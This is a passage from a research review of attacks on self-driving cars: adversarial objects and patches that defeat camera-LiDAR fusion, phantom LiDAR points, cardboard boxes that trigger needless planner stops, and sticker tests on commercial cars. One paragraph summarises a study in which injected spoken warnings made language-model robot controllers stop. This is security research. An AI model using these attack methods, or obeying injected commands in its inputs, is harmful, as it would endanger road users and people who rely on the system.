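Laser pulses can fool a LiDAR and printed patches can fool a camera, but many automated vehicles fuse data from both sensors. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor therefore often recommend fusion as the defence. How well fusion works depends on what the software does when the data from the two sensors conflict.

### When the camera and the LiDAR disagree

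Suppose a pedestrian stands 25 metres ahead of the car. The camera shows them clearly, but an attacker has removed their points from the LiDAR data. The outcome depends on the stage at which the software combines the two sources.

In early fusion, data from one sensor become part of the input for processing the other. One common version first draws a box around a pedestrian in the camera image, then searches the LiDAR points in that direction for the pedestrian's position and size. If an attack has removed the pedestrian's LiDAR points, the network can only output no detection or place a box around something else in that direction, even though the pedestrian was correctly detected in the image.

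In feature-level fusion, separate network layers convert each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that describe the scene, and later layers combine them into one list of objects. In a much simplified version, the network adds up the evidence:

score = w<sub>C</sub> × camera evidence + w<sub>L</sub> × LiDAR evidence

If the camera evidence for the pedestrian is 0.9 and the LiDAR evidence is 0.1, a network that weights the two equally gives a score of 0.50. A network that weights the camera at 0.3 and the LiDAR at 0.7 gives 0.34. If the software discards everything below 0.4, only the first network reports the pedestrian. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses them with attacks in mind.

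In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a final step, often a set of hand-written rules, compares the two lists of objects. The versions of Apollo and Autoware.AI that researchers attacked used late fusion. The final step must handle objects that only one detector reports.

| Rule for an object that only one detector reports | To hide a real object, the attacker must fool | To invent an object, the attacker must fool |
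|---|---|---|
| Keep it | both sensors | either sensor |
| Discard it | either sensor | both sensors |
| Follow the LiDAR | the LiDAR | the LiDAR |

None of these rules stops every attack on a single sensor. The software can rely on the sensor the attacker left alone, as the usual argument for fusion suggests, only if it knows which one that is. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, point out that software can raise an alarm when the sensors disagree but still not know which to trust. If the car stopped at every disagreement, an attacker could stop it by fooling either sensor.

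### One object shaped to fool both sensors

If the camera and LiDAR detectors both miss an object, the rule that combines their results makes no difference. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) made both detectors miss an object by changing its shape. A dent changes both where laser pulses bounce off the object and how it looks in an image.

The team started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone one metre tall, and shifted points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each dimension. For each candidate shape, a program calculated the camera image and LiDAR points that the object would produce on a recorded road, ran the two detectors on them, and adjusted the shape to lower the sum of the detectors' confidence scores.

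Apollo's LiDAR detector made the attack difficult to optimise because it divides space into cells and uses figures such as the number of points in each. Moving a point slightly usually leaves it in the same cell and changes nothing, which gives no indication of which direction would help the attack. The team replaced the abrupt change at the edge of each cell with a smooth but steep curve. Their method succeeded in all scenes, compared with 9 per cent for a genetic algorithm, which tries variations without needing a direction, and 8 per cent for random dents of similar size.

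These rates come from 100 scenes in the KITTI recordings, with the object placed digitally 7 metres ahead of the car. The team tested four pairs of detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, and counted an attack as a success only if both detectors missed the object. The cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in succeeded in 91 to 97 per cent. A cone optimised for varying positions succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

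They then put the cone into the LGSVL simulator, in the middle of a single-lane road. A car running Apollo 5.0 with a camera and a LiDAR approached it at 30 km/h. The car hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs, and it stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. Neither detector reported the adversarial cone in any frame, so the tracker had nothing to follow and its settings could not affect the result.

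The runs differed only in small random variations in the car's path and the timing of sensor messages. They show that the result was repeatable on that road, but they cover only one cone, one speed and one scene. The team optimised the cone on KITTI scenes rather than on the simulator's images, which strengthens the evidence. However, a 3D model in a simulator has exactly the intended shape and surface, which a printed cone may not.

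The physical tests were more limited. To test the attack on LiDAR, the team drove a car around a 3D-printed cube with 75-centimetre sides. An older Apollo detector found an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 scans and the adversarial cube in 1 of 108. The team then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors together in a laboratory, using a cone about one seventh of full size on a paper road. Apollo's detectors found the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both missed the adversarial one at 18.

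At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car at 30 km/h needs almost 6 metres to stop under full braking, so it would be too late to stop before the cone. Only digital tests show both detectors missing the cone at distances where braking would still help.

The collision rate is also a poor measure of harm, because a car that hits an ordinary plastic cone usually suffers no serious damage. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fill the cone with metal so that it weighs over 100 kilograms, or scatter nails behind it. The attacker would need full knowledge of both detectors, although objects made for one pair of detectors fooled the other pairs about 75 per cent of the time.

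### False points behind a real car

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, confirmed that fusion stops simpler attacks. They added phantom cars, each made of up to 200 false points, to KITTI scans, as earlier studies had done with LiDAR alone. Three of four fusion networks reported the phantom in fewer than about 5 per cent of cases, because the images showed no car there. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the detectors can still exploit the fact that a single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance.

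The team then placed the false points in line with a real car. The camera's box around that car corresponds to a frustum, a region of space that widens with distance. A car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away fills about 4 degrees of the camera's view, and at 32 metres the same 4 degrees span 2.3 metres. False points anywhere in the frustum fall inside the camera's box, so they appear consistent with the image.

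In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. The team placed 20 false points in a random cluster 7 metres behind it. The fusion network Frustum PointNet, which reports only one object per camera box, then reported the car at the false points instead of at its true position.

The main experiment simulated over 75 million attacks on three LiDAR-only detectors and four fusion networks, two using early fusion (Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet) and two using feature-level fusion (AVOD and EPNet). For nearly every real car between 15 and 60 metres away, the right number and placement of false points could create a phantom, though Frustum ConvNet did better beyond 40 metres. At 35 metres, a suitable attack could also hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

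The team tried placing 2 to 200 points from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it, and counted a car as attackable if at least one combination of number and position worked. These figures are therefore not success rates. A real attacker would have to choose a combination in advance, and the success rate for a fixed choice was often lower, especially for nearby cars.

The attack also defeated CARLO, the check that counts laser beams passing through a reported car. With the four fusion networks, CARLO missed at least 99.7 per cent of the phantoms because the real car already blocks most of the beams that would have passed through them. An attacker can also exploit CARLO by placing false points behind a real car so that beams seem to pass through it. At 50 metres, this made CARLO reject the real car in over 40 per cent of attempts.

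The team used a real laser and a VLP-16 LiDAR to move a cluster of false points steadily nearer to and farther from a target car. The laser and the LiDAR were both stationary, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could keep the laser aimed at a moving victim.

### From the false points to the brakes

The team tested whether a phantom would last by passing detections from recorded scenes to a Kalman-filter tracker that rejects implausible jumps. In one scene, a car stood 35 metres away across a junction. The attacker injected ten clusters over two seconds, each closer than the last, and the tracker accepted eight. By the end, the predicted time to impact was about one second. In a highway scene, five clusters in one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away. Adaptive cruise control would probably speed up in response, but the team did not test this.

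They also tested Apollo, which uses late fusion, but not in a closed loop. They found no way to alter LGSVL's sensor data while the car was driving, so they recorded a drive, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on the result and replayed its commands in the simulator. The false points appeared in front of the car ahead, and Apollo made an emergency stop in its lane. This method is sound until the car brakes, because the commands until then matched those of the original drive. After that, the recorded sensor data no longer correspond to the car's position, so the test does not show whether Apollo would have recovered.

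The study reports a single needless stop, with no success rate and no crash. The stop may also have had little to do with the frustum. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to Apollo giving more weight to LiDAR results than to camera results. If so, Apollo might also have braked for false points that matched nothing in the image. A run with the same points beside the car ahead, outside its camera box, would test this.

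### Patches that attack only the camera

Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera. Fusion networks rely mainly on LiDAR, and the ones they examined were nearly as accurate without camera images. But in a network that adds features from both sensors, a change in the image features still alters the sum, and the LiDAR data don't cancel it out.

The team tested six fusion networks on 375 frames from the nuScenes dataset. PointAugmenting uses early fusion, and the other five use feature-level fusion. They placed patches digitally, either on the road to hide everything nearby or on a single object. The table shows mean average precision for the road patch and the detector's average confidence in the target for the object patch. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, serves as a comparison.

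| Network | Road patch: precision (%) | Object patch: confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4 → 35.3 | 0.71 → 0.17 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6 → 55.3 | 0.71 → 0.22 |
| TransFusion | 75.8 → 75.9 | 0.66 → 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 → 80.8 | 0.66 → 0.11 |
| UVTR | 85.0 → 86.2 | 0.89 → 0.19 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 → 71.6 | 0.73 → 0.18 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 → 51.4 | 0.96 → 0.10 |

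The road patch failed against four of the six fusion networks. It also failed against BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR, so the four networks' resistance may come from how they process images rather than from the LiDAR. Patches on the object worked against every network. They lowered the fusion networks' confidence by 79 per cent on average and BEVFormer's by 90 per cent, so an intact LiDAR helped only a little.

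These results cover only the detector. The team also optimised the road patches for a stationary car, for example one at a junction, so the patches may work less well against a moving one. In a physical test, they photographed three pedestrians with a printed patch and inserted the photographs into 30 nuScenes frames, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. Average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. This shows that the pattern still works when printed, but the test did not include a car driving towards the pedestrians.

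Two closed-loop studies described earlier tested attacks on the camera alone in a car that also has a LiDAR. RoboTack, the malware that alters camera images, succeeded most often with pedestrians. Until Apollo's LiDAR detector registered a pedestrian, the car had only the camera's information and nothing to fuse it with.

In the other study, from 2026, Sahu and colleagues tested Transfuser and Interfuser and found that constant camera blur ruined both agents' driving, although their LiDAR data were intact. Transfuser's network apparently did not switch to the LiDAR when the images became useless, even though the LiDAR presumably still returned points from whatever the car hit. However, blurring every image is more like breaking the camera than hiding one object with a patch.

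A third closed-loop study, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, concerns a different kind of fusion, in which cars share LiDAR data with each other. It does not show whether a camera would have corrected the false positions.

### A practical barrier or an untested defence

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, argue that researchers wrongly assume that fusion is secure. Of the 48 papers they reviewed, only seven attack fused perception, and many of the others recommend fusion without testing it against the attack they describe. The earlier count of 4 fusion tests among 59 attacks also suggests that fusion is rarely tested.

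Their demonstration adds little to this argument. They pasted photographs of real pedestrians into KITTI images and added matching clusters of LiDAR points, to imitate an attack with infrared light and lasers. A fusion network that reports a pedestrian in this data is working as intended, because both inputs contain one. The demonstration doesn't show whether an attacker could produce such inputs, which is the difficult question. They estimate that the attacker would have to align the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds.

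They also attribute the shortage of tests to the expensive equipment and precise timing that attacks on two sensors require. An attacker faces much the same obstacles, so this partly supports the view that fusion is a practical barrier. The barrier is clearest against phantom cars made of laser points, which mostly failed against fusion networks unless the attacker placed them in line with a real car. It is weaker against an attacker who wants to stop a car whose software follows the LiDAR, and it does not help against an object that both detectors miss. The attacker only has to leave such an object on the road, which requires no timing.

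The crash evidence does not show how much fusion protects a car from attacks. Cao and colleagues showed that fusion fails when both detectors fail, which would be true of any fusion rule. RoboTack changed the camera's data inside the car, which a printed patch cannot do. Neither study tested the same car under the same attack with and without fusion, which would directly measure how much fusion helps. Suppose that under attack a car crashed in 80 of 100 runs using only its camera and in 20 of 100 using fusion, and that without an attack it crashed in 5 of 100 either way. The attack would then cause 75 extra crashes without fusion and 15 with it, so fusion would have prevented four fifths of them. The result might be very different for an attack on the LiDAR, so the experiment would have to test attacks on each sensor separately.

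## Semantic denial of service: searching planners for needless stops

A planner may stop needlessly even when the car perceives the road correctly, because its rules are stricter than the situation requires. An attacker who knows such a rule can stop a car with ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, without fooling any sensor. Sensor fusion can't prevent this because it only helps when perception is wrong.

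Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, define semantic denial of service as changing a normal driving decision into an overly cautious one, so that the car fails to complete its trip or completes it much less well. They look for cases where the car makes an emergency or permanent stop, or gives up a manoeuvre that the route requires, such as a turn or a lane change.

In a semantic denial of service, every module keeps running and follows its code, so a monitor that only looks for crashed or hung programs would find nothing wrong. The attack also differs from classical denial of service, such as flooding a web server with requests. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes the classical form as exhausting computing power or bandwidth, and the semantic form as exploiting how a system interprets its situation. *SlowTrack*, which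 overloads an object tracker, is closer to the classical form.

If someone puts a box in the middle of the lane, the car should stop, as a human driver would, so a stop is not needless just because an attacker caused it. Attacks on perception can also cause needless stops, as with the patches that made end-to-end agents brake, but a planner that stops for a phantom car is making a reasonable decision based on false information. Wan and colleagues looked for cases in which a planner stops needlessly even though its information is correct.

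### Why cautious planners are exposed

Planners leave a margin around objects and usually brake when they find no safe path. This caution keeps many other attacks from causing a crash, but it gives an attacker who only wants to stop the car many more ways to succeed.

Companies also have stronger reasons to avoid collisions than delays. Wan and colleagues expect production planners to be as cautious as possible, because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and halt a business. This is a hypothesis, since they tested open-source planners. Lead author Ziwen Wan said in a University of California, Irvine, statement that the software "can err on the side of being overly conservative".

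### An empty lane that counts as blocked

Apollo 5.0 contains a simple example. When the car follows a lane, the planner checks whether the lane is wide enough. It starts with the lane's left and right boundaries and adjusts them for nearby stationary obstacles. Each obstacle on the left moves the left boundary inward to 0.4 metres beyond the obstacle's edge, unless the boundary is already farther in. Obstacles on the right move the right boundary in the same way. If the remaining width is less than the car's width, 2.11 metres by default, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

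The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. If a box stands right beside such a lane on each side, the planner calculates a remaining width of

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

This is less than 2.11 metres, so on a single-lane road the car stops and stays there, although the lane is empty. A human driver could pass with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side.

The boxes can be up to 5 metres apart along the road, but they have to be close to the lane. If each box is d metres outside the lane line, the remaining width is 2.7 − 2 × (0.4 − d), which is below 2.11 metres only if d is less than about 10 centimetres. A single box leaves 2.3 metres, so it does not block the lane. Boxes outside the lane can't block a lane wider than 2.91 metres.

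The planner applies one fixed margin on every road, even where a standard lane is too narrow for it. Wan and colleagues found the same design error in Apollo 6.0, the latest version at the time.

### How PlanFuzz searches for needless stops

The team found the flaw with PlanFuzz, a tool that generates many traffic situations and checks how the planner reacts. This kind of testing is called fuzzing. A fuzzer can easily detect a software crash, but it is harder to detect when a planner has been too cautious.

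PlanFuzz searches for needless stops using planning invariants. Each invariant combines a driving situation, conditions on nearby objects, and a behaviour that the planner must keep up as long as those conditions hold. The invariant for a single-lane road is roughly that the car must keep driving as long as all stationary objects are completely off the road, other vehicles are either following the car or driving in the opposite lane, and pedestrians are off the road and not heading towards it. PlanFuzz has invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking, based on common driving norms such as those in California's driver handbook.

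PlanFuzz then generates objects that meet the conditions. It picks random types, sizes and positions within 80 metres of the car and moves any object that breaks a condition. For example, it moves a box that starts in the road to the nearest spot beside the road. If a later change pushes a box from the right verge into the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the left verge, which preserves the direction of the change and keeps the search varied. Finally, it gives vehicles and pedestrians lawful speeds and paths.

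The planner's output does little to guide the search, because the car keeps driving until some change makes it stop. PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the code came to a stop decision. A developer first marks the lines of source code where the planner decides to stop or give up a manoeuvre. This took one of the researchers less than an hour. PlanFuzz then traces which comparisons in the code lead to those lines and records the numbers being compared in every run.

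In the lane example, the most important comparison is between the remaining width and the car's width. If one box stands right at the left lane line and the other is 30 centimetres to the right of the lane, the remaining width is 2.20 metres, 9 centimetres more than the car needs. At 25 centimetres, the surplus is only 4 centimetres. The car drives on in both cases, but the smaller surplus shows that the search is closer to blocking the lane. At 20 centimetres, the lane counts as blocked.

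PlanFuzz combines all these comparisons into one number:

distance = Σ (steps from the comparison to the stop decision) × (how far the comparison is from changing its result)

The second factor ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 if the code never reached the comparison. Comparisons that affect the stop decision only indirectly get a smaller weight.

An evolutionary search then tries to reduce the distance. In each generation, it changes some objects, swaps others between situations, and keeps the situations with the smallest distances. It ends when the planner breaks an invariant or when the smallest distance has not shrunk for 100 generations.

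### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They recorded 40 drives in the LGSVL simulator and used each planning decision as a starting point. The paper's evaluation lists 28,789 starting points, but its introduction lists 11,912. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.AI.

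| Planner | Situation | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects just outside a narrow lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | Car close behind in the same lane | No lane change, destination never reached |
| Apollo | Passing a blocking vehicle | Object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocking vehicle | Boxes off the road | Permanent stop |
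| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian standing near the crossing | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Two bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Two cars in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

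According to the paper, eight flaws can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. Another causes an emergency stop. The seven include the flaw involving the pedestrian leaving the crossing. That pedestrian would eventually be gone, so to make the stop permanent, the team suggests a relay of small robots, which Apollo would treat as pedestrians because it can't identify them.

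The recorded drives for Autoware cover only lane following, while those for Apollo cover all eight situations, so Autoware's shorter list does not mean that its planner is better.

Only one of the nine flaws is probably a programming bug. When Apollo checks whether an obstacle blocks its view, it keeps values from the previous obstacle, so two small boxes on opposite sides of the road count as one very wide obstacle. The other eight flaws result from safety margins or rules that are too strict. For example, Apollo assumes that a pedestrian near a crossing is approaching if the angle between their walking direction and the direction to the car is less than 90 degrees. Someone who has finished crossing and walks along the pavement towards the car meets this condition. According to *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), which describes one of Apollo's planners, hand-written decision rules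 are easy to tune but don't cover every situation.

The team also tested whether PlanFuzz needs its special features. Each version of the tool had ten attempts of up to 24 hours at every starting point. The full tool took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 seconds without the step that makes objects meet the conditions. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws. The comparison somewhat favours PlanFuzz because the team used only starting points from which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw.

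Wan and colleagues checked every flaw by hand and report no false alarms. That result depends on accepting their invariants, and a more cautious engineer might think a car should stop when a gap leaves it 30 centimetres on each side. The search also can't prove that a planner has no other flaws.

### Three attacks on the complete software

PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position of every object, so any fault it finds comes from the planner. In a real car, detection errors could make the boxes seem closer or farther away than they are. The team therefore tested three of the attacks in LGSVL with the complete driving stack, including perception, and ran each simulation more than ten times.

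In the first, the car ran Autoware on a single-lane road with a cardboard box on each side. Autoware requires 1.2 metres between the car and any obstacle, three times Apollo's margin. Two boxes can therefore block a road up to 4.35 metres wide, and they can block a 2.7-metre lane even when each is more than 80 centimetres outside its edge. The car braked when it detected the boxes, stopped about 10 metres before them and was still there after about 30 minutes.

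The team then marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and drove a Lincoln MKZ with a LiDAR along the lane by hand. They ran Autoware's object detection and planner on the recorded data, and the planner decided to stop in every frame. The test was open-loop, but this matters less than in most attack studies because the objects don't move. If the car had stopped at any point, its sensors would have kept recording nearly the same scene, so the planner would probably have kept deciding to stop.

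These tests largely answer the objection that PlanFuzz assumes perfect perception, at least for Autoware, where the boxes can be far from the lane. The objection is stronger for Apollo's lane check, which the three attacks did not include. There the boxes must be within about 10 centimetres of the lane, so a detection error of that size could let the car through.

The second attack used Apollo's rule for junctions where every road has a stop sign. The car waits for all vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it, and the planner counts any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, even one parked off the road. If the car is waiting for only one object, it drives on after a time limit, so the attacker needs two bicycles. The car never left the stop line when two bicycles were parked nearby, but it crossed the empty junction normally without them.

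In the third, a car driving behind the victim prevented Apollo from changing lanes. The planner ignores vehicles only if they are more than 2.5 metres to the side of the target lane's centre. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a 2.11-metre car drives in the middle of the next lane, its nearer side is

3.5 − 2.11/2 = 2.45 metres

from the target lane's centre, so it counts as being in the target lane. This works in lanes up to 3.55 metres wide, and in a 3.6-metre lane the attacker only has to drive 5 centimetres off-centre. In the simulation, Apollo gave up the lane change and missed its turn, although the target lane was empty.

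The attacker has to stay within 8 metres of the victim. A driver keeping a two-second gap is that close only below about 14 km/h, so in faster traffic the attacker would have to tailgate. A passenger might notice the tailgating, but the planner's decision would still be wrong.

A needless stop can also lead to a rear-end collision if the car behind is too close. Wan and colleagues show such collisions in video demonstrations but don't give a collision rate. As with the mirror attack, the outcome would depend on the following distance and the reaction time of the driver behind.

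### Fewer needless stops or fewer collisions

The programming bug needs only a patch, but changing the other rules could make collisions more likely. Reducing Apollo's margin from 0.4 to 0.29 metres would let the car use the 2.7-metre lane. The margin also protects against detection errors, though. If the detector places a box 35 centimetres farther from the lane than it really is, a car that leaves an apparent gap of 0.4 metres still misses the box by 5 centimetres. With a gap of 0.29 metres, it would hit the box.

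The table shows this trade-off for a 2.11-metre car. The calculation uses a normal distribution for the error in an obstacle's sideways position, with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, an invented but plausible figure. The last column gives the probability that the obstacle is closer than it seems by more than the margin.

| Margin on each side | Widest lane that two boxes can block | Error exceeds the margin |
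|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 2.51 m | 9.1% |
| 0.3 m | 2.71 m | 2.3% |
| 0.4 m | 2.91 m | 0.4% |
| 0.5 m | 3.11 m | 0.04% |

Reducing the margin from 0.4 to 0.3 metres makes such an error about six times as likely and still leaves a 2.7-metre lane one centimetre too narrow to pass through. A smaller margin would also help attackers who shift an object's apparent position, because a smaller shift would be enough to cause a collision.

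Wan and colleagues instead suggest a margin that depends on speed. A car slowed to 10 km/h can stop within 65 centimetres under full braking, and brushing a cardboard box at that speed does little harm. It could therefore pass the boxes with a small margin and keep a larger one in faster traffic, so the attack would cause a short delay instead of a permanent stop. The team left the design for future work because the right margin also depends on vehicle size and road conditions.

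They also propose detecting suspicious arrangements, such as objects on both sides of a narrow lane. Detection alone would not get the car moving, because the planner would still need a rule for driving between the objects.

The rules about other road users involve a similar trade-off. If Apollo ignored all stationary bicycles at a stop sign, it would no longer wait for parked ones, but it might also pull out in front of a cyclist waiting their turn. Applying the time limit to any number of bicycles would be safer, especially if the car then moved off slowly.

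### Later tools

Most research on testing planners looks for collisions and broken traffic rules. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the structure of Apollo's planning code to generate tests, much as PlanFuzz does, but to find hazards. It found 520 hazardous behaviours with 15 root causes in 20,635 test cases.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, searched for needless detours. They compared Apollo 7.0's path with the one it took before they changed the scene, rather than writing invariants. They started from six drives where they had confirmed the path was the best one, and added traffic cones and vehicles where these should not affect it. They divided the map into 2-metre squares and counted the path as changed if the two paths shared no more than 60 per cent of all the squares that either covered. On a straight 100-metre drive, moving into the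 next lane for 30 metres would count as a change, but 20 metres would not.

In a four-hour search for each of the six drives, the tool found 63.9 changed paths on average. The researchers unanimously judged 38.7 of them to be worse than the original. Random changes under the same placement rules produced 35.4 changed paths, of which the researchers confirmed 20.9. Seven existing tools that look for safety problems found between 1.8 and 17.2, and none found any in lane following, where cones at the edge of the lane mattered most. The researchers did not confirm about four in ten of the tool's cases, which shows how hard it is to define excessive caution, even with a path for comparison.

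Cheng and colleagues gave the planner perfect perception data and excluded every run in which the car failed to reach its goal. Their results therefore add detours to PlanFuzz's list but don't show how often Apollo 7.0 stops permanently.

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included perception. Its tool, TrashFuzz, places bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects in the LGSVL simulator, following Singapore's guidelines for streets and trees and the advice of waste companies. TrashFuzz needs no access to Apollo's code. It scores each drive by how close the car comes to breaking a traffic law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reaches 90, the score is 10, and a score of zero or less means a violation. The search then continues from the change that affected the score most.

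Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws tested, mostly because it hesitated or failed to proceed. It sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move. Some arrangements of objects made its traffic-light recognition report a red or yellow light indefinitely. Another made it report green when the light was red, so the same kind of search can also find dangerous behaviour.

Apollo also broke laws without any roadside objects, so the objects account for only part of its violations. Sun and colleagues split the laws into 82 possible violations, and Apollo committed an average of 7 with no objects, 13.25 with one and 19.75 with seven. Many of these errors also begin in perception, so they don't show that the planner itself is too cautious.

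None of these studies answers whether the current Apollo 11.0 or Autoware 2.0 would still stop for Wan and colleagues' boxes and bicycles.

### Learned planners and language models

PlanFuzz works only on planners with hand-written rules, but that kind of planner is still the default in Autoware 2.0. A neural network has no 0.4-metre constant to find or change, so Wan and colleagues suggest replacing the distance measure with the network's gradient, which shows how its output responds to small changes in the input. The invariants could stay the same, because they refer only to the car's surroundings and behaviour.

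Learned agents can also be too cautious. Interfuser, one of the end-to-end agents tested in CARLA, ran out of time on its route even without an attack. But the cause of a rare needless stop is harder to find in such an agent than in Apollo.

Language models add another way to cause needless stops. Steinberg and Gal studied four models controlling a simulated household robot that received a transcript of nearby speech. An attacker added a short warning to the transcript, such as "robot must stop immediately". With the five most effective phrases and no defence, the models stopped in 45 to 84 per cent of trials. Different warnings worked better than one repeated warning, and three different warnings stopped the models in 79 to 98 per cent of trials.

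The defences also made the robots less safe. Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average stop rate from 67.6 to 11.7 per cent, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. One model rarely stopped under this instruction but delayed its task in 98 per cent of attacked trials, mostly by acknowledging the warning. It also delayed its task in about two thirds of the trials without an attack. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the text reaches the model, since the model can't tell a false warning from a real one by its wording.

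The tests covered single decisions and short conversations, not physical robots or cars. The result may apply to a car whose planner takes spoken or written warnings as input, but a car can check many of these against its own sensors. SimLingo, the language-model agent that sometimes stopped for flowers on T-shirts, is closer to this report's subject, although its error began with image recognition.

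### Access to the code and help from remote operators

To find flaws, PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which outsiders have for Apollo and Autoware but usually not for commercial cars. Exploiting a flaw doesn't require the code and may take only two boxes. TrashFuzz needs no source code, but it needs a copy of the driving software to run in a simulator, up to 620 times per search. Without that copy, an attacker would have to experiment on real cars in traffic, which would be slow, though boxes on a verge would attract little attention.

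Boxes beside the lane stop only the automated car and look like litter, so other people have less reason to remove them. If an attacker put the boxes in the lane instead, they would stop every driver, and somebody would soon move them. The attack is therefore more useful against a particular company than for blocking a road in general.

Apollo and Autoware ran without a remote operator in the simulations, and an operator might have ended some of the permanent stops by freeing the car. Even then, on a single-lane road with 600 vehicles an hour, a car that waits three minutes for help holds up about 30 others. The operator also needs a way to override the rule that stopped the car, or the planner will stop for the same boxes again. Remote help does nothing against an emergency stop, which is over before anyone can respond. Wan and colleagues describe a robotaxi that called for remote help twice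 and got into more difficulty, but one incident doesn't show how often such help fails.

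## Evidence from production cars and robotaxis on the road

Outsiders can't search the code of commercial cars for flaws because manufacturers keep it secret, but they can rent a car and test attacks on it. Robotaxis also provide evidence, because people have deliberately obstructed them and many have stalled without any attacker.

### Stickers against four commercial cars

The largest such test is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Wang and colleagues, the group behind the stop-sign replay, tried published attacks on four cars from 2023 and 2024. They named five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. Each car shows the driver the signs it recognises. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

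The team used the three sticker attacks from the replay study, RP2, SIB and FTE. They did not know the cars' networks, so they optimised the stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 mph, the speed limit there. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not show the stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit sign on passing it.

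The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, with three runs each. In 28 combinations, the attack failed in every run. In the other two, the attack hid the stop sign in every run, both times from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against systems the attacker had not studied. FTE had fooled one unnamed production car in its inventors' tests, but it fooled none of these four.

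A combination that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, so no single combination is strong evidence. Together, the 28 failures are good evidence that these stickers rarely work on these cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

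The researchers also checked only the cars' displays. They drove the cars themselves, so the results don't show whether a car that stops automatically for signs would have driven on. The results also don't cover attacks that make a car misread a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

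### How remembering a sign defeats a hiding attack

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory for signs was one reason for the failures. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds, while the fourth dropped it within 20 seconds. An object tracker typically keeps an undetected object for at most 3 seconds, but the three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

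An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose the car can first detect a sign at distance d, drives at speed v and needs t seconds to store the sign. It then has m = d/(vt) chances. If the attack hides the sign with probability f at each chance, independently, then

probability that the sign stays hidden = f<sup>m</sup>

An attacker who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once in m chances, so the probability of success is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>, where f is the success rate for each chance. With five chances, an attack that fakes a sign 20 per cent of the time succeeds in 67 per cent of approaches, compared with 33 per cent for an attack that hides a real sign 80 per cent of the time but must succeed all five times.

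The team measured how often printed stickers hid a stop sign from ordinary detectors in each 5-metre stretch of the last 30 metres. They then used a version of this formula to calculate the effect of memory at 25 to 35 mph. The last two columns are averages over six detectors that the attacker had not studied.

| Attack | Detector known: average miss rate | Detector known: hidden despite memory | Detector unknown: average miss rate | Detector unknown: hidden despite memory |
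|---|---|---|---|---|
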